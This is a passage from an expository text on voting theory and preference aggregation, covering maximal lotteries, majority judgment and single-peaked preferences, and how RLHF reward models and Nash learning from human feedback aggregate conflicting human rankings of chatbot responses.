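Brandl and colleagues note that the probabilities can also serve as shares of time or a budget. Instead of drawing lots, the panel could use D for four months, B for three and C for two. An online radio station could play songs in similar proportions. Cai and Zheng (2026) point out in *Asymptotic Universal Alignment* that Nash learning from human feedback, a method for training language models, aims for the same mixture.

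Shares work only if the options are divisible. A convent could rotate its abbesses, but four ninths of a bridge is useless, and switching policies every few months may be worse than keeping any one of them. The shares also aren't proportional to support. When 22 judges prefer one project and 20 prefer another, the maximal lottery gives the whole budget to the first. A panel that wants to divide money in proportion to support would do better to use each option's share of first choices, as random dictatorship does.

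### Lotteries over lotteries

Everyone may also prefer some other lottery to the maximal one. Scott Garrabrant, a researcher in the theory of AI alignment, tried to fix this problem in a series of forum posts that began with *Voting Theory Introduction* (2022). In his example, three people must choose a leader, and each wants the position. Each gives a value of 1 to leading, 0 to being led by either of the others, and 0.2 to having no leader. Having no leader beats each candidate by two votes to one, so the maximal lottery gives it a probability of 1. But all three would prefer to pick the leader at random with equal chances, which has an expected value of 1/3 for each of them. This preference cannot be inferred from their rankings, which would be the same if having no leader were worth 0.9.

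Garrabrant would ask judges to give each option a numerical value, and would let every lottery over the options compete as an option. Each judge prefers the lottery with the higher expected value. These preferences can form cycles too. If three candidates vote on their own chances of winning, which start at 60, 40 and 0 per cent, the second and third would prefer 0, 60 and 40. The first and third would then prefer 40, 0 and 60, and the first and second would prefer to return to the original chances. Garrabrant therefore applies the idea of a maximal lottery again, this time to the lotteries. The group draws a lottery and then draws an option from it.

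It is hard to show that such a "maximal lottery-lottery" always exists. Von Neumann's theorem covers finitely many options, but there are infinitely many lotteries. Extensions to infinite games usually require payoffs to change smoothly, whereas here a tiny change in a lottery can switch a judge's vote. Garrabrant reports in *Open Problem in Voting Theory* that he and Sam Eisenstat could not find a proof. A commenter proposed one and withdrew it after finding counterexamples to a key step. Lorxus (2024) obtained an existence result in *(Geometrically) Maximal Lottery-Lotteries Exist* by changing the definition to use the geometric mean of the judges' values. Under that definition a majority's favourite need not win, so the result does not settle the original question.

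A group could use the method without a proof if it allowed only finitely many lotteries, such as those whose probabilities are whole percentages. Garrabrant tried two such approximations for three candidates and three voters, and each candidate's chance of winning differed by at most 0.3 percentage points between the two. The harder problem in practice is that judges must report how much they value each option, and they can exaggerate.

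## Avoiding cycles by asking for grades or narrowing the disagreement

Like Garrabrant's method, grading gets more information from the judges than a ranking does, but it is simpler. Each judge grades every option on a common scale, and the panel ranks the options by their median grade, which is the middle one when an option's grades are sorted. Since each option has one median grade, the result cannot contain a cycle.

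In this example the judges still have Condorcet's three rankings, but they grade the options from 0 to 5:

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Judge 1** | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| **Judge 2** | 2 | 5 | 3 |
| **Judge 3** | 3 | 2 | 4 |
| **Median** | 3 | 4 | 3 |

B wins, although two of the three judges prefer A to B. The majorities still form a cycle, but the panel no longer uses them.

### Arrow's conditions for grades

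The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy restates Arrow's conditions for grades and shows that median grading meets all of them when the number of judges is odd. Independence now means that the order of x and y depends only on the judges' grades for x and y, which is true of medians. If every judge grades x above y, x also has the higher median. No judge is a dictator, because if one judge gives A a 4 and B a 2 while at least two others give A a 2 and B a 4, B has the higher median.

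This does not contradict Arrow's theorem, which covers only rules that use rankings. With eight grades available, the judges who cast the 42 ballots could keep their exact rankings and still make any of the four options win. For example, 21 judges rank C first or second. Suppose that these judges and one other give C, and any option they prefer to C, grades from the upper four, and that all other grades come from the lower four. C is then the only option with a median in the upper four. The same method works for A, B and D, because each of them is also in the top two on 21 ballots.

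The restated independence condition also assumes that judges would not change their grades if the list of options changed. Suppose C drops out of the three-judge example, and each judge now gives 5 to the better of the two remaining options and 0 to the other. A then beats B, as it would in a majority vote. So the old problem can return when judges grade options relative to each other.

### Majority judgment

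Medians often tie when there are only a few grades. Majority judgment, a method devised by the mathematicians Michel Balinski and Rida Laraki, breaks these ties by comparing two options' sorted grades from the middle outwards, one pair from each option at a time, until the pairs differ. An option ranks higher if its pair is better in one place and no worse in the other. If each option is better in one place, the one whose two grades are closer together ranks higher.

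Balinski and Laraki (2017), in *Majority Judgment vs. Majority Rule*, report how six jurors at a Paris university used the method in 2015 to rank applicants for doctoral fellowships. Two of the applicants had these grades:

- First applicant: Excellent, Very Good, Very Good, Very Good, Very Good, Good
- Second applicant: Excellent, Excellent, Very Good, Very Good, Good, Passable

Both applicants have two Very Goods in the middle. The first applicant's next pair is two Very Goods, and the second's is Excellent and Good, so the first ranks higher. The second would have won a majority vote by three jurors to two, with one indifferent.

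Balinski and Laraki think that majority rule can be wrong even with two options. Suppose five judges give these grades:

| | Judge 1 | Judge 2 | Judge 3 | Judge 4 | Judge 5 | Sorted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **A** | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 4, 3, 2, 1, 0 |
| **B** | 3 | 2 | 1 | 5 | 4 | 5, 4, 3, 2, 1 |

When five judges grade two options, A can win a majority vote by three to two even though B's grades are better at every rank, from each option's best grade to its worst. This can happen when three judges slightly prefer A and two strongly prefer B. Balinski and Laraki call this the domination paradox. In a French poll before the 2012 presidential election, François Hollande's grades dominated Nicolas Sarkozy's. The same grade totals could have come from voters who preferred Sarkozy by 60 per cent to 26, although Hollande narrowly won the actual run-off.

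Balinski and Laraki accept majority rule when two options are polarised, meaning that no judge grades both options higher than another judge does. If the five judges who gave A the grades 4, 3, 2, 1 and 0 had given B the grades 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, in that order, B would have won the majority vote too. They proved that, for large electorates and a sufficiently fine scale, majority judgment is the only method that agrees with majority rule on polarised pairs and meets their versions of May's and Arrow's conditions.

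Medians also limit what a judge can gain by exaggerating. A judge who has already graded an option above its median cannot raise the median by giving an even higher grade. With averages, a judge can raise an option's result unless they have already given it the highest grade. Under averaging, each of the nine judges in one figure-skating competition that Balinski and Laraki analysed could have produced exactly the order they wanted. Majority judgment still leaves some incentive to exaggerate, because a judge who wants A to beat B can help A by lowering B's grade from above its median to below it.

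Under majority judgment, an option can also lose because it gains support. Suppose three judges give A the grades 1, 3 and 3, and B the grades 2, 2 and 4. A wins with a median of 3 to B's 2. Two more judges then give A the highest possible grade, 5, and B a 4. A's median stays at 3, but B's rises to 4, so B now wins. Majority judgment therefore violates positive involvement, which minimax and Split Cycle satisfy.

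### When judges mean different things by a grade

The domination paradox is a problem for majority rule only if a 4 from one judge means the same as a 4 from another. Otherwise there is no reason to sort the judges' grades into a single list. Morreau's *Grading in Groups* describes two teachers whose grades mean different things. Mr Easy gives a B for a mark of 60 per cent, while Ms Measly requires 85 per cent for a B and may give a D for 65.

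| | Mr Easy | Ms Measly | Average mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Jack** | 63% (B) | 88% (B) | 75.5% |
| **Jill** | 89% (B) | 64% (D) | 76.5% |

Jack has the better grades, but Jill has the higher average mark. Someone who saw only the grades would choose Jack and could not tell that Jill's average was higher.

If a panel knows nothing about where its judges draw the lines between grades, it can learn from the grades only how each judge ranks the options, because the same opinions could have produced any other set of grades in the same order. Suppose some way of combining the judges' underlying opinions satisfies independence. Morreau uses Arrow's theorem to show that such a panel cannot rely on any rule for combining grades to agree with it, if the rule always gives a complete ranking, accepts any rankings of at least three options, respects unanimity and has no dictator.

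This is an extreme case, and a small panel can do much better. It can define each grade, discuss borderline examples and have all its judges grade the same few samples before they start. Morreau doubts that an electorate could do the same, because nobody can train millions of voters to use "Good" in the same way. He allows that strict and lenient graders might cancel out in a large group.

Different standards can even be useful. If one judge passes only outstanding proposals and another fails only terrible ones, their verdicts together can separate three levels of quality, although each judge uses only two grades. *Supergrading* (Morreau 2020) develops a method that uses such differences and shows that a group with diverse standards can outperform a less diverse group of individually better graders.

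### Comparing the strength of preferences

A panel could ask each judge for numbers, which economists call utilities, that show how strongly the judge prefers one option to another. Amartya Sen proved in 1970 that using utilities does not avoid Arrow's impossibility unless they can be compared between people.

A utility scale, like a temperature scale, has an arbitrary zero and unit. If judges' scales are not comparable, the panel must get the same result when it multiplies one judge's numbers by a positive constant or adds a constant to them. Suppose a judge values x at 10 and y at 0. Dividing by 10 and adding 5 turns these numbers into 6 and 5. The same method can turn any two unequal numbers into any other two in the same order, so the panel can learn from them only which option the judge prefers. A third option, z, could help measure the gap between x and y, for example if y were halfway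 between x and z. But under independence the panel cannot use z when comparing x and y, so it is left with only the judges' rankings.

How the judges' scores must be comparable depends on how the panel uses them. Adding scores requires a common unit, so that one point means the same amount for every judge. Choosing the option that is best for whoever is worst off requires common levels instead, so that a given score means the same level for every judge. Median grading also requires common levels, but it doesn't require equal gaps between grades.

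A common unit is easiest to find when judges estimate the same external quantity, such as how many lives a policy would save. Finding one is much harder when judges score options by what they themselves want. Arrow thought that comparing the strength of different people's wants had no meaning. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Sen argued that someone ranking policies by their effects on society may need comparable measures of people's welfare. But a panel cannot check whether one judge's point equals another's, so it has to decide how much each judge's points should count.

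Many panels avoid the question by normalizing each judge's scores so that the worst option gets 0 and the best gets 1. This assumes that the difference between the best and worst options matters equally to every judge. A judge who scored the options 51, 50 and 49 then has as much influence as one who scored them 100, 50 and 0. Normalizing may share influence fairly, but it discards much of the information about intensity that the panel asked for. It also magnifies errors if the first judge's small differences were guesses.

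Another drawback of normalizing is that the result can change when a losing option drops out. Suppose two judges have normalized scores of 1 for A, 0.9 for B and 0 for C, while a third gives 1 to B, 0.5 to C and 0 to A. B wins with 2.8 points to A's 2. If C drops out, each judge's preferred option gets 1 and the other gets 0, so A wins by two points to one. With two options, normalized scores always give the same result as a majority vote.

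Some panels instead subtract each judge's average from that judge's scores, then divide by the spread of those scores. This corrects for harsh or lenient judges, but it assumes that every judge sees equally large differences between the options. If the judges scored different options, it also assumes that each judge's options were equally good on average.

### Single-peaked preferences

A panel can also avoid cycles if its judges' disagreements are limited in certain ways, for example when their preferences are single-peaked. This means that the options can be arranged along a line, the same one for all judges, so that each judge likes options less the further they are from a favourite in either direction. A judge can rank two options on opposite sides of the favourite in either order.

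Suppose five judges are choosing a budget of 10, 20, 30 or 40 million:

| | First | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Judge 1** | 10 | 20 | 30 | 40 |
| **Judge 2** | 20 | 10 | 30 | 40 |
| **Judge 3** | 20 | 30 | 40 | 10 |
| **Judge 4** | 30 | 40 | 20 | 10 |
| **Judge 5** | 40 | 30 | 20 | 10 |

The judges' favourites, in order, are 10, 20, 20, 30 and 40, so the median is 20. Judges 1, 2 and 3 prefer 20 to any larger budget, and judges 2 to 5 prefer it to 10, because 20 is either their favourite or closer to their favourite. Therefore 20 beats every other option and cannot be part of a cycle. If we remove it, the remaining preferences are still single-peaked, so the new median favourite beats the rest. Repeating this gives the full majority ranking: 20, 30, 40, 10. The economist Duncan Black proved in 1948 that this works for any odd number of judges with single-peaked preferences.

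If the panel asks each judge only for a favourite and picks the median, no judge can gain by lying. Judge 5 already wants more than 20, so asking for an even larger budget would change nothing, and asking for less than 20 could only lower the result. The Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem does not rule this out, because it assumes that judges may have any ranking. With an even number of judges, ties can still be inconsistent. The panel can prevent this by adding one fixed ballot that fits the line, chosen in advance.

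Single-peakedness is a strict condition. With four options, only eight of the 24 possible rankings fit a given line. The best line for the 42 ballots is C, B, D, A, and it fits only 23 of them, those with the rankings DABC, DBAC and CBDA. Balinski and Laraki describe an experiment during the 2002 French presidential election in which 2,587 voters could approve of any number of the 16 candidates. If their preferences had been single-peaked, sincere voters could have cast at most 137 different ballots, but the voters cast 813.

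But a panel can avoid cycles without fully meeting the condition. Barbaro and Kurella suggest that a few lines of political conflict may give voters' preferences enough order to prevent cycles most of the time.

### Whether discussion helps

List, Luskin and colleagues (2013), in *Deliberation, Single-Peakedness, and the Possibility of Meaningful Democracy*, tested whether discussion brings preferences closer to single-peakedness. They measured the largest share of participants whose rankings are single-peaked on the same ordering of the options. For the 42 ballots, this share is 23, or 55 per cent. With strict rankings, it cannot fall below two thirds for three options or one third for four. In their simulations of a million random profiles with three options, a higher share made a Condorcet winner more likely.

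The data came from Deliberative Polls, which bring a random sample of the public together for a weekend. Participants answer a survey and receive briefing materials with arguments for and against each policy. They then discuss the issue in randomly assigned small groups, question experts and policymakers, and answer the survey again.

Preferences were closer to single-peaked after the weekend. The increase was larger for issues that had received little public attention, and for participants who seemed to have learned more. Agreement on the best policy did not generally increase, so it does not by itself explain the change.

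List and colleagues suggest that participants may instead agree on what the choice is about. Coal is cheap but dirty, natural gas is cleaner but costs more, and wind is the cleanest and most expensive. People who learn this may still disagree about how much to pay for cleaner energy, but they can agree on the order of the three options from cheapest to cleanest. Participants could also produce the same pattern by copying the rankings of politicians they trust. This is less likely to be the whole explanation because the change was larger among those who learned more. But comparing answers from before and after the weekend cannot separate the effect of discussion from that of the briefing materials.

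*Deliberation, Single-Peakedness, and Coherent Aggregation* (Rafiee Rad and Roy, 2021) reports computer simulations in which rational discussion tended to bring preferences closer to a similar pattern that allows ties between neighbouring favourites. When participants were strongly biased towards their own opinions, however, discussion tended to create inconsistent group preferences rather than remove them. The participants were simulated, but this result is a reason for a panel of stubborn experts not to assume that more discussion will help.

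Some critics also argue that it is hard for people with different values to agree on a single dimension. The choice of dimension can affect the outcome as much as the discussion does. A chair who presents energy policy as a trade-off between cost and pollution puts natural gas in the middle, which makes it a likely compromise. Ordering the sources by how soon they could be available might put a different option in the middle.

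### Choosing a remedy when there are several criteria

Grades suit a panel whose criteria have no common unit. Boyer-Kassem applies majority judgment to an astronomer choosing between the theories of Ptolemy and Copernicus around 1600:

| | Accuracy | Consistency with accepted physics | Simplicity |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Ptolemy** | Good | Good | Fair |
| **Copernicus** | Good | Bad | Very Good |

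Both theories have a median grade of Good. Ptolemy wins because his outer grades, Good and Fair, are closer together than Copernicus's, which are Very Good and Bad. If simplicity counts twice, Copernicus wins because his two middle grades are Very Good and Good, while Ptolemy's are Good and Fair.

Taking the median grade is safer across judges than across criteria. One judge's extreme grade may be a mistake or an attempt to influence the result, but a very bad grade on one criterion may be the most important fact about an option. A medical treatment with excellent grades for cost and convenience should not win if its grade for safety is terrible. A panel that takes medians across criteria should set a minimum grade for any criterion where good grades elsewhere cannot make up for a bad one.

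The order in which grades are combined can change the result with medians, as it can with majorities. Boyer-Kassem gives an example in which combining each scientist's grades first favours one theory and combining the grades on each criterion first favours the other. He recommends combining each scientist's grades first unless everyone shares explicit definitions of the criteria, as reviewers for a funding agency may.

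Adding up scores is better when the panel can express its criteria in a common unit, such as money or years of healthy life, and the judges are estimating the same quantities. If the scores express personal preferences, the panel should state how it makes them comparable.

Discussion is most promising when judges disagree about facts or have not settled what they are comparing. It can rule out cycles if it leaves the judges disagreeing only about how to weight two criteria. Suppose an odd number of judges agree on every option's scores for cost and pollution, add the scores up with weights, and differ only in the weights. If we line up the judges by the weight they give to cost, the order of any two options reverses at most once along the line, so the judges who prefer one of them are all at the same end. A majority that starts at one end must include the middle judge. The majority therefore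 agrees with the middle judge on every pair, so its order is that judge's ranking and cannot contain a cycle.

With three criteria, this protection can fail. If one judge cares only about intelligence, another only about beauty and a third only about wealth, majority votes on May's three marriage partners produce Condorcet's cycle. But the same argument still rules out a cycle if the judges agree on the scores and on every weight except the balance between two criteria, so a panel does not have to settle all its differences.

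## Training language models on conflicting human rankings

People who compare a chatbot's answers usually work alone and only say which of two is better, so grades and discussion are rarely available as remedies. Developers mostly use these comparisons for reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). A judge sees a prompt with two responses and picks one. From many such labels the developer trains a reward model, which gives each response a single number, its reward. The Bradley-Terry model connects rewards with choices. It assumes that the probability that a judge prefers x to y depends only on the difference between their rewards:

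P(x over y) = σ(r(x) − r(y)), where σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^(−t))

Two responses with equal rewards each have a 50 per cent chance of being preferred, and a response whose reward is higher by 1 has a 73 per cent chance. The developer chooses the rewards that make the observed labels most probable, then trains the language model to produce responses with high rewards while penalizing it for moving too far from its original behaviour. Direct preference optimization (DPO), a popular shortcut, skips the separate reward model but in theory leads to the same result.

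The method treats disagreement between judges as random error around a shared opinion. Halpern and colleagues point out that when judges really disagree, fitting one set of rewards amounts to applying a voting rule, even if the developer didn't intend to choose one.

### Why a single reward cannot represent a cycle

If most judges prefer response A to B, B to C and C to A, rewards that agreed with all three majorities would have to satisfy r(A) > r(B) > r(C) > r(A), which is impossible. Liu, Long and colleagues (2025) prove in *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* that when no two responses tie, rewards can agree with every majority if and only if there is no cycle. Without a cycle, the majorities form a ranking, and rewards can be assigned in that order.

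Dong, Yu and Poupart (2026), in *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning*, show that a reward model cannot reproduce the sizes of the majorities in a cycle. In Condorcet's example, two thirds of the judges support each step of the cycle, which corresponds to a reward difference of 0.69. The three differences would add up to 2.08, but reward differences around a closed chain always add up to zero. The best the model can do is give A, B and C the same reward and predict an even split on every pair.

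A mixture of several reward models can reproduce a majority cycle, which a single reward model cannot do. If one model ranks the responses ABC, another BCA and a third CAB, and each represents a third of the judges, the mixture reproduces the two-thirds majorities for A over B, B over C and C over A. Halpern and colleagues describe a method that fits a small set of reward models in this way. *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* (2026) instead splits a single preference model into a part that ranks all responses by general quality and a part that may contain cycles, for matters such as style. Both approaches describe the disagreement more accurately than a single reward model does, but the developer still has to decide which response the chatbot should give.

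### Reward learning as Borda's rule

An ordinary reward model produces a ranking even when majority preferences form a cycle. Its ranking matches Borda's if the developer has unlimited labels, judges compare every pair equally often, and the model can assign any reward to each response. Halpern and colleagues trace the mathematics to a 1929 paper by Ernst Zermelo on tournament results.

The proof is short. Let P(x, y) be the share of judges who prefer x to y, and count a comparison of x with itself as a tie. The best rewards maximise the sum of P(x, y) × ln σ(r(x) − r(y)) over all pairs. Setting the derivative for each r(x) to zero gives

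Σᵧ P(x, y) = Σᵧ σ(r(x) − r(y))

The left side is the number of comparisons x wins, divided by the number of judges, so it orders the responses by Borda score. The right side is the model's prediction for x, which depends on x only through r(x) and increases with r(x). Therefore, one response has a higher reward than another exactly when it has a higher Borda score.

Suppose A, B, C and D from the 42 ballots are four responses to one prompt. Only differences between rewards matter, so we can set the average reward to zero. The best-fitting rewards are then 0.12 for D, 0.02 for B, 0.00 for A and −0.14 for C. These rewards predict that 57 per cent of the judges prefer D to C, but 57 per cent actually prefer C to D.

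The gaps are small, but further training can magnify them. In theory, the trained model produces each response with a probability proportional to its original probability times e^(s × reward), where s is the strength of the training. If all four responses start at 25 per cent, a strength of 10 raises D to 57 per cent and lowers B to 22, A to 17 and C to 4. At a strength of 50, D reaches 99 per cent.

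Like Borda's rule, a reward model can score another option above a Condorcet winner, even one that most judges rank first. In an example from *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025), three people rank blue first, red second and green third, and two rank red first, green second and blue third. Red gets the highest reward, although a majority ranks blue first.

### Missing comparisons and near-duplicates

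If judges compare some pairs more often than others, the ranking can change completely. *Stackelberg Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) makes this point with Condorcet's cycle, and the 42 ballots provide another example. If the judges compare only A with B, A with C, and C with D, the model can fit these three results exactly, and it ranks the responses A, B, C, D. D falls from first to last because the data no longer include its victories over A and B.

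The Stanford textbook chapter *Aggregation* warns that developers may collect more comparisons for some kinds of response, such as long or controversial ones, and that different groups of judges may label different pairs. In such cases, the link with Borda's rule is only approximate.

Near-duplicates are another problem, because language models often produce many paraphrases of the same answer. As with any use of Borda's rule, adding a copy of C that half the judges prefer to the original puts A and B ahead of D. Halpern and colleagues describe a remedy by Ariel Procaccia and co-authors, which weights each response by the share of the space of possible responses that lies closest to it. If C and its copy each get half of C's former weight, D is first again. They proved that this keeps rewards stable when near-duplicates are added, if preferences change gradually from one response to a similar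 one. But the result depends on the chosen measure of similarity.

### Majority labels and Copeland's rule

Many developers collect several labels for each pair and keep only the majority's choice. Every P(x, y) for two different responses is then 0 or 1, and the same proof shows that the rewards rank responses by their number of majority victories, which is Copeland's rule.

On the 42 ballots, A and D have two victories each, and B and C have one each. The best fit gives B and C a reward of −0.55 each. It gives A and D 0.55 each, although 27 of the 42 judges prefer D to A. A's 22 to 20 win over B counts as much as D's 27 to 15 win over A. D's lead over C is also four times as large as before, so training of the same strength would change the chatbot's behaviour much more, although no judge has changed a ranking.

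One clear advantage of majority labels is that a Condorcet winner always has the most victories and so gets the highest reward. In *Theoretical Tensions in RLHF*, Xiao, Shi and colleagues (2025) use this kind of result to explain why RLHF works well in practice although it violates many conditions from social choice theory. They show that RLHF respects majority rankings and Condorcet winners under certain assumptions. According to Dong and colleagues, the main assumption is that each pair has a label from only one judge. That label counts as the majority label by default, but it may differ from what most judges would have chosen.

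### Nash learning from human feedback

*A Minimaximalist Approach to Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2024) uses ties like the one between A and D to argue for choosing at random. Researchers at Google DeepMind proposed a similar method, Nash learning from human feedback, which replaces the reward model with a preference model. The preference model takes two responses and estimates the probability that a judge prefers the first. Because each pair has its own estimate, it can represent a cycle.

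The developer then treats training as a game between two policies. A policy is a way of responding to prompts, with a probability for each possible response. Both policies answer the same prompt, and each one's payoff is the probability that a judge prefers its answer. Training looks for the policy π with the best result against its strongest opponent π′:

max over π of min over π′ of P(π over π′)

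Neither player has an advantage, so the best policy wins at least half the time against every opponent. Developers cannot check every possible opponent, so they train the model against versions of itself. In practice, training also penalizes both players for moving away from the original model.

For one prompt and no penalty, the solution is a maximal lottery. On the 42 ballots the chatbot would therefore mix B, C and D:

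| Response | Comparisons won | Reward from all labels | Reward from majority labels | Probability under Nash learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **D** | 68 | 0.12 | 0.55 | 44% |
| **B** | 64 | 0.02 | −0.55 | 33% |
| **A** | 63 | 0.00 | 0.55 | 0% |
| **C** | 57 | −0.14 | −0.55 | 22% |

A lottery seems easier to accept here than in a committee, because a chatbot answers similar prompts many times and a user who dislikes an answer can ask again.

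Liu and colleagues see the mixture as a way to preserve minority preferences, since strong training on a reward model tends to make a chatbot give the same answer every time. However, a maximal lottery always picks a Condorcet winner if there is one, so the method protects minorities only where the majorities form a cycle. Even then, it can give no probability to a response such as A, which six of the 42 judges rank first. It also doesn't completely remove the problem of paraphrases. Halpern and colleagues note that near-duplicates, however close, can affect the other responses, although exact copies do not.

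### Whether cycles occur in real feedback

Liu and colleagues also prove that cycles become almost certain as the number of responses grows. Their theorem assumes at least three judges, each of whom ranks all n responses at random. The probability of a cycle is then at least 1 − c₁e^(−c₂n), where c₁ and c₂ are positive constants. Dong and colleagues wrongly describe this as a result about a growing pool of annotators. Adding judges does not make cycles almost certain, because three randomly ranked responses form a cycle only 8.8 per cent of the time even with very many judges.

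Majority cycles become much more likely as the number of responses grows. When three judges rank three responses at random, the chance of a cycle is one in eighteen. A set of 300 responses can be divided into 100 separate groups of three, each with an independent chance of forming a cycle. The chance that none of them does is (17/18)^100, or about 0.3 per cent.

The theorem also covers a model in which some responses are better than others. Each response has a weight, and judges fill each place in their rankings by drawing from the remaining responses with probabilities proportional to the weights. The weights must stay within fixed limits, so no response can be arbitrarily worse than the rest. Under the same assumptions, the chance that a Condorcet winner exists falls towards zero as the number of responses, n, grows. With three judges, it falls roughly in proportion to 1/√n.

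This last result may be of very little use for realistic numbers of responses. Liu and colleagues' upper limit on the chance of a Condorcet winner includes the factor (2B/A)^(2m), where m is the number of judges and B/A is the ratio of the largest weight to the smallest. With three judges and a ratio of 10, this factor is 64 million, so the limit stays above 100 per cent until there are more than a quadrillion responses. The true chance may fall much sooner, but that does not follow from the theorem.

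Votes from real users show much weaker signs of cycles. *Attention-Limited Reward Learning* (2026) looks for cycles in 15,001 decisive votes on 74 pairs of language models from Chatbot Arena (now LMArena). About 4.2 per cent of the variation in the results was cyclic, meaning that no set of scores could reproduce it. Sampling noise alone would produce 2.5 per cent on average. A similar calculation for the 42 ballots gives 83 per cent. In another sample from the same website, *Cost-Aware Best-LLM Identification using Dueling Feedback* (2026) found that GPT-4 was a Condorcet winner, although the preferences among the models did not form a consistent order.

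These votes compare whole models across many prompts, so they do not show how often majorities form cycles among responses to one prompt. Measuring that would require many judges to compare the same three or more responses, but most feedback has only a few labels for each pair. Language models used as judges may also add cycles that do not occur in any group of people's rankings. In *LFQA-HP-1M* (2026), three such judges gave inconsistent answers at rates between 4.7 and 15.3 per cent.

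Some cycles may not matter much, because it makes little difference where a developer breaks a cycle if most people would accept every response in it. *Hidden Consensus* (2026) used three judges for each of 107 prompts, and for 79.4 per cent of the prompts, at least two of the judges accepted more than one response.

### When a reward model overrules unanimous judges

Borda's rule always respects a unanimous preference, but a real reward model may not. The model has to score responses that no judge has seen, so it calculates each reward from features of the response and cannot set the rewards independently. In the simplest case, the reward is a weighted sum of the features. Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2024) proved in *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* that such a linear reward model can rank two responses against the preference of every judge.

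A small version of their construction has six responses in three pairs of near-copies. Three judges rank them X1, X2, Y1, Y2, Z2, Z1, and two judges rank them Z2, Z1, Y2, Y1, X2, X1. All five prefer Z2 to Z1. The best Bradley-Terry fit gives the first feature a weight of 0.22 and the second a weight of 0.09:

| Response | First feature | Second feature | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| **X1** | 2 | 1 | 0.53 |
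| **X2** | 1.9 | 1 | 0.51 |
| **Y1** | 1 | 1 | 0.31 |
| **Y2** | 0.9 | 1 | 0.29 |
| **Z1** | 0 | 0 | 0.00 |
| **Z2** | −0.1 | 0.05 | −0.02 |

Z1 gets a higher reward than Z2. Reversing them would require giving the second feature more than twice the weight of the first, which would fit the many other comparisons less well. Weights of 1 and 3 would have produced the majority's ranking of all six responses, including the unanimous preference. The model could therefore have represented the right ranking, but the fitting procedure did not find it.

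The theorem covers every loss function (the measure of error that training minimises) that falls below its value at zero somewhere and is either strictly convex, or convex and never decreasing as the error grows. This includes the usual loss function for Bradley-Terry models. In *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment*, Nasipuri, Chowdhury and Roy (2026) found an incorrect value in the proof, but it is easy to correct.

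Majority labels do not solve the problem. Ge and colleagues proved that with linear rewards, every rule that uses only the direction of each majority sometimes overrides a unanimous preference. They propose a rule that fills the ranking from the top. For each place, it goes through the responses in order of how many others they beat by majority, and picks the first that a linear reward could put there without overriding a unanimous preference. If there is a majority ranking that a linear reward can represent, the rule returns it. But the rule requires that a linear reward can represent each judge's own ranking.

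The same failure can occur when the judges are criteria. *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* treats principles such as helpfulness and low toxicity as the judges, so a response that is better on every principle can get a lower reward. According to Nasipuri and colleagues, the failure persists if the reward is a polynomial of limited degree instead of a weighted sum. The reward preserves unanimous preferences if the comparisons cover all directions in the space of features evenly. The example with six responses doesn't meet this condition, because most of its comparisons involve large differences in the first feature.

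In a more flexible approach, Nasipuri and colleagues first let each response's reward differ slightly from the weighted sum. They look for the smallest differences that respect all unanimous preferences and as many majority preferences as the cycles allow. Another version also penalises the weighted sum when it gets a comparison wrong, because only the weighted sum can score new responses.

They tested this on data from the Habermas Machine, an AI system that drafts statements for groups to agree on. In each group, five people had ranked four statements. The table shows how often the weighted sum contradicted the group:

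| | Ordinary linear model | New method |
|---|---|---|
| Unanimous preferences | 2.24% | 0.44% |
| Other majority preferences | 22.71% | 1.72% |
| All preferences | 17.51% | 1.39% |

This is a large improvement, but the test used the same statements as the fitting, so it does not show that the new method makes fewer mistakes on other statements.

### More features and more visible cycles

Adding features would help a reward model tell responses apart, but Dong and colleagues argue that it can also expose cycles. In their example, majorities of two thirds prefer y₁ to y₂, y₂ to y₃ and y₃ to y₁. If the model uses only one feature, and y₁ and y₃ have the same value for it, the model treats them as the same response. Because y₁ beats y₂ and y₃ loses to y₂, the combined response ties with y₂, which hides the cycle. A second feature separates y₁ from y₃ and exposes the cycle, which no rewards can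 fit.

The model's avoidable error comes partly from responses it cannot distinguish and partly from preferences that no single set of rewards can fit. With more features, the first part tends to shrink and the second to grow. This pattern appeared in real preferences about jokes, sushi and chatbot answers, and the total error was often lowest with an intermediate number of features.

A reward model with more features need not use the extra ones, so with unlimited data and perfect fitting its lowest possible total error could never be higher. Cycles are therefore not a reason to hide information from a reward model. The intermediate minimum probably reflects limited data or imperfect fitting. In the example with three responses, the total error is the same with one feature or two, because the best fit in both cases gives all three responses equal rewards.

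### How much usefulness each method can lose

*Distortion of AI Alignment* (Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang, 2025) compares methods by how useful the resulting chatbot is to its users on average, whereas the comparisons so far have used rankings. The paper assumes that each response has a utility between 0 and 1 for each user, and that a user prefers x to y with probability σ(β(u(x) − u(y))). Here β measures how reliably users pick the response they value more. At β = 5, a user who values one response at 1 and another at 0 picks the better one 99.3 per cent of the time. A method's distortion is the worst-case ratio of the highest average utility that any policy could achieve to the average utility of the policy that the method produces.

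Some loss is unavoidable, because comparisons do not fully show how much users care. Suppose β is 5 and 20 per cent of users value one response at 1 and all the others at 0. The remaining 80 per cent value that response at 0 and all the others at 0.1. The majority's weak preferences balance the minority's strong ones, so every response wins almost exactly half its comparisons. Yet the response the minority prefers has an average utility of 0.20, and the others only 0.08. If each user makes only one comparison, no method can reliably find the better response.

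Gölz and colleagues proved that with one comparison per user and many possible responses, no method can guarantee a distortion below (β/2) × (1 + e^(−β))/(1 − e^(−β)), which is 2.53 for β = 5. Nash learning achieves exactly this. The proof uses the fact that for β = 5 and average utilities U,

P(x over y) − 1/2 ≤ 1.25 × U(x) − 0.49 × U(y)

The Nash policy wins at least half the time against every other policy, including the one with the highest average utility. So the left side is at least zero when x is the Nash policy and y is the best policy. The best policy therefore has at most 1.25/0.49 times the Nash policy's average utility, or 2.53 times with unrounded constants.

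Distortion can be higher for RLHF. Without a limit on how far training can move the model, the guarantee is the square of the same expression, or 6.4 for β = 5, and for large β the worst-case distortion is at least about β, twice that of Nash learning.

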